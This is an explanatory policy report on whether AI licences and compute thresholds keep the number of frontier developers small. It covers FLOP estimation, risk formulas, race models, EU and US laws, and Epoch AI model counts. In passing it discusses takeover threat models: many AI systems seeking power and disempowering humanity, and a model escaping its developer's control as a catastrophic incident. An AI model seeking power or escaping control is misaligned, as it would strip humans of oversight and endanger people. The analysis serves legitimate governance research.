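# Do licensing and compute thresholds keep the number of frontier AI developers small?

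## What are AI licences and compute thresholds, and why would the number of developers matter?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the organisations able to build AI models about as capable as the best at a given date. Some proposals for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe depend on there being few such developers, and their supporters often name licences and compute thresholds as legal tools for keeping the number down. A licence is a permission that a developer must hold before it trains or releases certain models. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which some rule applies to the model or its developer. For example, the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.

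Either tool might make individual developers more careful, but whether it also keeps their number small depends on details that are often not clear from the words "licence" and "threshold".

### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, performed over the whole training of a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Their example is the NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI work, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so training a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold in a week would take about 53,000 of them. In practice it takes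 two or three times as many, because large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50 percent of a chip's peak speed.

That last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a widely used database of AI models. The same page explains a shortcut for language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

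The European Commission (2025) works through a case in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The model has 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of 10^25. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, exceeds 10^25. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 by the shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 by a fuller calculation, a gap of about 6 percent. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. For these models, P should include only the active parameters.

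Outsiders know much less about a model's training compute than its developer does. The European Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30 percent. Epoch AI's "confident" estimates could be off by a factor of three either way, and its "speculative" ones, including the one for GPT-4, by a factor of about 31. People also disagree about what to count. The Commission includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even discarded samples, but excludes exploratory research and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. A model near a threshold can therefore fall on either side of it, depending on what is counted.

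### Sorting developers and limiting them

A compute threshold by itself only determines which developers a rule covers. A developer is covered if it meets every condition of the rule, and it must then carry out the rule's duties. If those duties are to notify a regulator, test the model and report accidents, a hundred developers can cross the threshold and all keep developing models.

Much of the literature treats compute thresholds as a way to sort models for scrutiny. Heim and Koessler describe the threshold as an "initial filter" for identifying models that deserve a closer look from regulators. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives it the same role, arguing that training compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Erben and colleagues think it works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Heim and Koessler do worry about the number of developers a threshold covers,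 because oversight will cost more as computing gets cheaper and less wealthy developers cross it. That is one of their reasons for raising the threshold over time, which would exempt those developers from the rule and leave them in business.

The most important difference between licences here is whether their number is limited. A quality licence, such as a driving licence, goes to any applicant who meets set standards. A quantity-limited licence exists only in a set number, like the medallions that New York requires of its yellow cabs, so a qualified applicant may still go without. A law can attach either kind to a compute threshold by forbidding anyone without the licence to train a model using more than a given amount of compute. Only a quantity-limited licence fixes the number of developers in advance, since a quality licence allows as many as can meet the standards.

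A threshold holds the number down only if the law forbids work above it, rations that work, or makes it so costly that some developers give up. Prohibition appears mostly in proposals for treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global development project, with the original restrictions still binding everyone outside it, which would leave one developer. The effect of cost is harder to judge. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for regulating these developers, acknowledges that any such rules bring compliance costs and that companies may move to places with lighter rules. Such moves lower the count in one country but not worldwide. Cost alone may also deter few developers, because training compute tracks spending, so those above a high threshold are the best able to pay for compliance.

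### The argument for few developers

The simplest argument for keeping the number of frontier AI developers small begins with mistakes that allow no second try. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a "first critical try" at making a very powerful AI safe. In a similar sense, a critical attempt means building or deploying a system dangerous enough that nobody could correct a failure afterwards.

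Suppose that n developers each make one critical attempt, that every attempt has the same chance p of ending in disaster, and that the outcomes are independent. A single attempt goes well with probability 1 − p, and all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of disaster per attempt (p) | 5 developers | 12 developers | 60 developers |
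|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 11.4% | 45.3% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 71.8% | 99.8% |

Nobody has measured p, so these values are only illustrative. If p is 2 percent, a risk that one developer might convince itself to accept, the combined risk is roughly 10 percent for five developers, a little over 21 percent for twelve and 70 percent for sixty. The bottom row is also conceivable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials who fear falling behind a rival could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, and compares several powers doing so at once to global Russian roulette.

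A reader commenting on the forum copy of Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) made the same argument by comparing each new AGI to a ball drawn from an urn of safe and unsafe ones. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) More projects mean more draws, and one unsafe AGI may be enough to cause disaster. If each attempt has a 2% chance of causing disaster (p = 2%), 228 attempts bring the overall chance to 99%. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes an extreme case, in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. Bergal thinks this is more likely if progress depends more on software than on computing power, and if organisations cannot keep their software secret for long.

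When n and p are both small, the total risk is close to n × p, so halving either one has about the same effect. Cutting the number of developers from twelve to six lowers the total from 21.5 percent to about 11 percent, and so does halving the risk of each attempt. A threshold that triggers serious safety work could therefore reduce the total risk as much as one that removes half the developers. The argument for limiting the number of developers specifically has to assume that p is hard to lower, or that p rises with n.

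It also assumes that a single failure anywhere would be a global disaster. The reader with the urn defended this by arguing that if some actors tried to destroy humanity and equally well-equipped actors tried to protect it, humanity would lose. Another participant in the thread worried more about a single misaligned AI with no rivals than about misaligned systems in a world that also contains powerful aligned ones. If aligned systems can contain a misaligned one, its failure is not critical in the sense above, and the formula overstates the danger. The argument seems to depend mostly on whether they can, and neither side has much evidence.

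### What the formula leaves out

Independence is the weakest assumption. Developers use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they may well fail for the same reason. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that p is zero if it is easy and 4 percent if it is hard. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance of disaster with sixty developers falls from 70 percent to 46 percent. In the extreme case, where everyone succeeds or fails together, adding developers does not raise the risk at all. But shared causes can also increase the danger. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* describes cases in which many AI systems seek power at around the same time, without coordinating, and together disempower humanity, even though each attempt looks survivable on its own.

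Developers also train and release models repeatedly. If each makes k critical attempts, the exponent becomes n × k, so five developers with twelve attempts each carry the same 70 percent risk as sixty developers with one. A cap on the number of developers may therefore reduce the risk very little if it doesn't also limit their pace.

Racing makes p depend on n, the number of teams. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can each gain speed by skimping on safety. Only the winner's AI gets built, so there is always exactly one critical attempt, and adding teams changes the risk only through how much they skimp on safety. In the model, μ is how much ability counts in the race compared with risk-taking, and e is how much each team would hate to see another win. When no team knows anyone's ability, including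 its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ and e both at 1, the chance is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability counts for a lot. More teams then make the race safer. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the paper's formula gives a risk of 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a similar race, points to an opposing effect. A larger group is more likely to include at least one member that cuts corners, and that member then wins.

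Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which a catastrophe at any one lab ruins all of them. If the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs, adding labs makes each one race harder. If every lab brings its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. With three labs, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if they race and 4.1 percent if they follow a common rule on how much of their computing power goes into research. Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario as an input, so the exact gap deserves little trust. Still, within the model, limiting the pace greatly reduces the risk without reducing the number of developers.

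The formula also leaves out the benefits to everyone of one developer's success. In the forum thread, one of the Forethought note's authors answered that "one good apple" might save the bunch. A single responsible lab could find a way to make AI safe and share it, or produce convincing evidence of danger that changes how everyone else behaves. More developers mean more chances of that. How much this helps depends on what anyone can learn before the critical attempt. A commenter on *Irretrievability or Murphy's curse of oneshotness upon ASI* complains that people conflate two claims: that the critical attempt has to go right, and that earlier experiments and failures can teach us little about how to get it right. The formula requires only the first claim. Someone who rejects the second can expect p to fall as developers learn from one another.

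Having only one developer makes n in the formula as small as possible, but it may also give that developer, or the government behind it, more power than anyone should have. Forethought points out that a lone project would face fewer outside experts able to expose wrongdoing and would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. The note's best guess, described as very uncertain, is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises the same worry about safety measures that reduce competition among AI providers. But the worry seems to weaken quickly once there is more than one developer. *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that having multiple projects could remove quite a lot of it, and a participant in the Forethought thread guessed that two projects are probably better than one and also better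 than six. That is only a hunch, but it fits the considerations above better than "as few as possible" does.

### Three different numbers

People who debate thresholds often don't specify whether they are counting models above a threshold, developers with at least one such model, or developers able to match the frontier.

The developers above a compute threshold may not be the ones at the frontier, and there can be more models above the threshold than developers. In a hypothetical case, Company A has trained four models above the threshold, and its best is as good as any in the world. Company B has trained one, which is a year behind. Company C has found better methods and matches A with a model below the threshold. Five models and two developers are above the threshold. Two developers are also at the frontier, but they are A and C, and the rule does not cover C.

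Even the number of models depends on how they are counted. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts distinct training runs, so it treats the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and its further-trained version, DeepSeek-R1, as one model. The number would be higher under a law that counted each released variant. The choice of threshold matters more. A fixed threshold is an absolute amount of compute, such as 10^25 FLOP, while a frontier-connected threshold moves with the largest training run so far, for instance at one tenth of it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but only 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run.

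The n in the formula is closest to the number of developers able to match the frontier, minus any that choose not to make a critical attempt. Forecasts like these count models, and one company can develop several. The number of models above a fixed threshold can therefore rise steeply while n stays the same.

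## Which laws and bills set a threshold, and does any of them limit entry?

Between 2023 and 2026, American and European policymakers produced seven main rules or bills that use a compute threshold. None requires a developer to get permission before starting to train a model. The one that would give officials the most power to halt training is still a bill. It would let them stop work on a particular model but would not bar new developers from entering the field.

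| Strongest power, weakest first | Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government | US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Ended January 2025 |
| Published safety framework, incident reports | California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| Published safety framework, incident reports | New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 |
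| The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Law since July 2026 |
| Order to restrict or withdraw a model from the market | EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| Order to suspend a model's training, use or release | US FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Bill, not law |
| Licence to export a finished model | US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Ended May 2025 |
| Permission to begin training | None | – | – |

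### The first three rules, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought the 10^26 threshold into American policy by requiring companies to report on models trained with more than that number of operations. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report current and planned training, the results of safety tests, and how they secured the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are enough to run a copy of the model). A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Officials could learn of a large training run before it began, but the order gave them no power to refuse it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

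The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure. Above that amount, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so the notice can be due before that run begins. A provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. The procedure does not prevent the provider from training the model while the Commission considers the argument.

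A model can also come under these duties without reaching 10^25. Article 51, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission classify a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission may also amend the threshold.

Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only in the European market. A developer that lost access to Europe could still train and sell models elsewhere.

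The weaker duties may also constrain developers less than they appear to. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and suggests that legal uncertainty about which incidents count may be part of the reason.

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, was the only one of the seven to require a licence for AI models. A company would have needed an export licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to most of the world. Models with openly published weights were exempt. The framework did not restrict which models American companies could train at home.

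The framework also came closer than the other six to a quantity limit, though on chips rather than developers. It capped imports at roughly 50,000 advanced processors per country through 2027 for most countries outside a group of close allies, unless the buyer obtained further approvals. That would have made entry harder, but not impossible, for developers in those countries. A developer with the whole allowance in NVIDIA H100 processors, running at 40 percent of peak speed, could have reached 10^26 operations in about two months. The cap never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most of the rules were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

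### Three state laws built on disclosure

*Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, as the first American state law aimed specifically at advanced AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The statutory definitions, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, cover anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A company can therefore become a covered developer on the first day of a training run, but it doesn't need permission to start.

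Covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with large revenues must also publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Violations can cost up to a million dollars each.

The developer writes its own framework, and the law doesn't set a level of risk at which training has to stop. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because evidence is thin and companies hold most of the expertise, the state lets them design their safety practices but requires them to disclose enough for officials to check. The report expects later laws to go further. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls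 mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Neither argument depends on keeping the number of developers small, and if anything, a law meant to produce evidence would produce more if more developers had to report.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in early 2026, follows much the same plan and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the larger ones will have to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. That prohibition would have blocked the release of a dangerous model but would not have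 stopped its developer from training another.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The consultancy KPMG (2026) describes the law as based on those of California and New York. Its main addition is a yearly audit of developers' safety practices by an independent third party, which Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) counts among its central requirements. Neither of the other two states requires such an audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers in Illinois must also run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and send monthly updates to any employee who raised one.

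An audit costs money and could embarrass a developer, which may be enough to change its behaviour. But any number of companies can meet an audit requirement and operate. KPMG warns that the federal government may challenge some of the state laws under Executive Order 14365.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would combine most of these duties in one federal law and add a power to suspend models. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). AI bills in general were moving slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. If this Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors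 will have to reintroduce it. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) adds that AI legislation from the next Congress would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

The bill's lowest threshold is 10^26 operations, which officials could raise but not lower. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Two higher tiers, based on revenue and AI spending, would add requirements. Large developers would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Very large ones would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate and report at least every six months.

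One provision for large developers is a registration requirement, as the bill's own heading says, although it looks a lot like a licence. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement gives only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. It includes nothing about safety, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete one. The duty starts 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, or a year after the bill becomes law if that is later. Because a company can't qualify until it has at least begun training a frontier model, a newcomer could start its first run before it had to file. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for companies that have spent at least a billion dollars on AI over three years.

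The only true licence the bill creates is for verification organisations. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, sees this as an advantage because licensed assessors can update their methods without Congress having to write technical standards into law. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan for assessing developers is adequate. The bill does not limit how many organisations can qualify, and it requires a yearly study of the market for them, including any barriers to entry. It does not mention barriers to entry for AI developers.

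A poor assessment would not by itself stop a developer. The verification organisation would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about them. The bill fines a developer that fails to obtain an assessment or respond to one, but it sets no penalty for receiving a poor one. Later regulations could require particular corrections. The organisation must refer an urgent danger to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

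### Emergency orders

The closest thing to a barrier to entry in these seven rules is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as the use of the model to help make a biological weapon or its escape from its developer's control.

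The procedure begins with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too immediate to wait. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it.

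A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The two stages together can therefore stop a model for about four and a half months. The Secretary can then renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. The Secretary must lift the order once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without it. Disobeying an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

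These powers are much stronger than any in the state laws, and they cover training as well as release. But each order must name a developer and one or more of its models. The bill counts a company as a frontier developer only once it has begun training a model above the threshold, so the Secretary could not use an order to keep out a company that had not yet started. The Secretary also could not act against a developer that used fewer than 10^26 operations to match the best models, however dangerous its model was. Once a company had begun its first run above the threshold, an order could stop the run partway through, although it may be hard to show that an unfinished model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe.

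An emergency order can prevent or delay one critical attempt, but it doesn't change n, the number of developers in the formula for the chance of at least one disaster. A company with four frontier models might lose the use of one and keep using the other three.

The bill's treatment of related models makes this less clear. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. Developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order against a company's best model could also delay its later models. If the order were renewed repeatedly, the company might fall too far behind to remain at the frontier. A small developer with a single line of models would be most exposed. The order would bind the company, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly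 worked with them to evade it. It would apparently not bind an unconnected rival that had trained on the same outputs, so even here the restriction applies to one company at a time.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin praises the bill for covering only a "handful of companies" and leaving startups alone. The narrow coverage is meant to spare other developers from regulation, and the sponsors don't present the bill as a way to limit the number of developers.

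The bill might even make a future training licence harder to introduce. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The auditing category includes requirements that a developer obtain certification "or other approval" as a condition of training, so the bill would probably block a state from licensing frontier training on safety grounds.

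Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, unless a later law expressly allowed another way. They could no longer use other existing powers for this purpose, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. The government's 2026 framework for assessing models' risks is separate. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it is officially voluntary and that companies face no enforceable penalty for departing from it.

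## How many developers were above the thresholds from 2023 to 2026?

By the end of 2023, three developers had announced a model above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP: OpenAI, Google and the start-up Inflection. Two years later there were at least thirteen. Far fewer had passed 10^26, the usual American threshold. The best estimates put xAI and OpenAI, and perhaps Anthropic, above it.

Most developers keep their training compute secret, so these counts rest on estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. Counted by the date on which each developer announced its model, the estimates give these totals:

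| Date | Models above 10^25 | Developers above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Developers above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 23 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2025 | at least 36 | at least 13 | at least 3 | at least 2 |
| August 2026 | at least 36 | at least 13 | at least 3 | at least 2 |

Once a developer crosses a threshold, it stays in the count. The last two rows are the same because Epoch has no compute figures for most leading models released since mid-2025. The real numbers for 2026 are almost certainly higher.

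### The first 33 models

Epoch AI's published list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025, with 33 models from 12 developers. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023 and released two months later. Another 19 models followed in 2024, when eight developers joined the list: Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Zhipu and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The first half of 2025 added ten models but only one new developer, Huawei.

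Much of the growth in models therefore came from companies that were already above the threshold. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together made 19 of the 33 models, while NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco made one each.

The number of models released each year above a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, had already grown from two in 2020 to more than 40 in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch found the 33 models by checking recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware, then searching public leaderboards for other models that scored as well as the weaker models known to be above 10^25. It checked Chinese leaderboards separately. The list covers only disclosed models, whereas California's SB 53 applies from the start of training, so the law could cover a developer months before the developer appeared on a list like this one.

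### How Epoch estimates compute that developers don't disclose

Epoch rates nine of its 33 training compute estimates as high-precision. For most of these, the developer published enough information to calculate compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. For Inflection-2, Inflection announced the compute figure itself, 10^25 FLOP.

When a language model's developer publishes too little to calculate its training compute directly, Epoch estimates the compute from benchmark scores. More training compute usually means better scores, so Epoch takes models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score for each benchmark. It then reads off how much compute the model would have needed to get its score on each benchmark, and takes the median. Newer methods need less compute to reach the same score, so Epoch fits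 the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

Epoch checked the method by leaving out one model with known compute at a time and estimating its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0. One of the largest errors was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24. It scored like a much larger model, and it isn't possible to tell an efficient model from a large one by test scores alone.

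An average error could put a model near the European threshold on the wrong side of it. Epoch estimates the training compute of both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the method overestimated either by a factor of 2.2, the true figure would be about 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

Epoch doesn't use benchmark scores for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do extra computation while answering and so may score better than their training compute suggests. It relied on circumstantial evidence instead. OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and it had the hardware for a training run of that size. Video generators lack common benchmarks, so Epoch compared OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train and produced worse video. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical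 compute estimate.

Epoch thought another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but it could not confidently rule out that they were above it. For some, the range of the estimate crosses the threshold. For others, Epoch had too little information to make an estimate, but the model's ranking and its developer's resources meant that a large training run was possible. If all 22 were above the threshold, the mid-2025 total would be 55 instead of 33.

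Errors in the compute estimates affect the number of developers less than the number of models, because a company with several models needs only one above the threshold to count. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, ByteDance and Zhipu each have at least one model that Epoch puts at 2.5 × 10^25 or more. The other five developers have no model above 2.1 × 10^25, but Epoch has high-precision estimates for three of them, Inflection, NVIDIA and Huawei. Aramco and Mistral are the least certain. Without them, there would still have been ten developers above the threshold in mid-2025.

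### What happened after mid-2025

The data that Epoch AI publishes alongside its rankings of model capability includes estimates above 10^25 for three later models: xAI's Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25. Alibaba is the thirteenth developer in the count, but it may not belong there because Epoch classes all three estimates as "speculative".

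The same data have no compute figure for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark, all released in the first half of 2026. All four very likely took at least 10^25 FLOP. Including other flagship models released since mid-2025, more than a dozen could be added to the count, though some may be existing models trained further, which Epoch would not count again. The total for 2026 seems more likely to be above 40 than to be 36. But these models wouldn't change the number of developers, because their makers crossed the threshold long ago.

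Epoch has also become less willing to estimate the training compute of older models. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 all had estimates on the list of 33 but have none in the newer data. A count restricted to models with a current estimate would therefore shrink, even though these models may have been above 10^25.

The developers most likely to join those above the threshold are Chinese. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 percent below the threshold, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. Its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January, is lower, at 5.8 × 10^24. In July, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TrendForce's *Kimi K3 Dominates Global Open-Source Models* (2026).

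The parameter count alone does not settle whether Kimi K3 is above 10^25, because only active parameters count. Suppose Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption. To reach 10^25 by the 6 × P × D shortcut, it would then need

10^25 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.6 × 10^10

or 56 billion active parameters, 2 percent of the total. Llama 4 Maverick activates about 4 percent of its parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B about 9 percent. Kimi K3 is therefore probably above the European threshold, which would make Moonshot the fourteenth developer. DeepSeek may be the fifteenth.

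### Models above 10^26

The first model that Epoch estimated above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, announced on 17 February 2025. Epoch had earlier expected the largest models to pass that threshold in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, so its forecast was off by only a few weeks.

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, which contained the American reporting rule, four weeks before xAI released Grok-3. No model released while the order was in force is known to have passed 10^26 operations. xAI may still have had to report Grok-3 during training, before anyone outside the company knew its size.

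OpenAI counts as above the American threshold of 10^26 because Epoch revised its compute estimate for GPT-4.5. The list of 33 used an earlier estimate of 6.4 × 10^25, which Epoch derived from benchmark scores and which left OpenAI with no model above the threshold. Epoch's newer estimate is 3.8 × 10^26, almost six times as high. By that estimate, OpenAI crossed the threshold at almost the same time as xAI, since GPT-4.5 came out ten days after Grok-3. The estimate for Grok-3 fell from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26, which is still above the threshold.

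It is less clear whether Anthropic had a model above the threshold. The older list included a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, but the accompanying explanation gave a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold. If Opus 4 was above it, the total at the end of 2025 was four models from three developers.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run. It based that estimate largely on xAI's public statements, which it says are often vague. Someone has probably trained a larger model since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. It is more likely that developers have kept larger runs secret than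 that this growth paused. Google and Meta may well have crossed 10^26 too, but no published estimate shows it.

### Counts made by law

Official counts would avoid some of this guesswork, but so far the laws have produced very little that anyone could use as a count.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that about five to eight companies fall under SB 53. But it also says in its explanation of the law that no current model reaches 10^26 and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which would leave hardly any companies covered. Epoch's estimates contradict that claim, with Grok 4 at about five times the threshold. The range of five to eight is plausible for 2026 if most of the companies with enough hardware have begun such runs, but it is an informed guess rather than a count of filings.

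Counting the safety frameworks that companies have published under SB 53 would give another number. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, have to publish one. A smaller company could cross 10^26 without having to publish a framework, and a company below 10^26 could publish one voluntarily. California also has no central register for developers to join. Each developer posts its own framework, as Anthropic did shortly before the law took effect.

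In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues write that one of the choices California faces early in implementation is which companies the policy should apply to. New York's registration requirement should eventually give state officials a list of developers, but only the larger ones.

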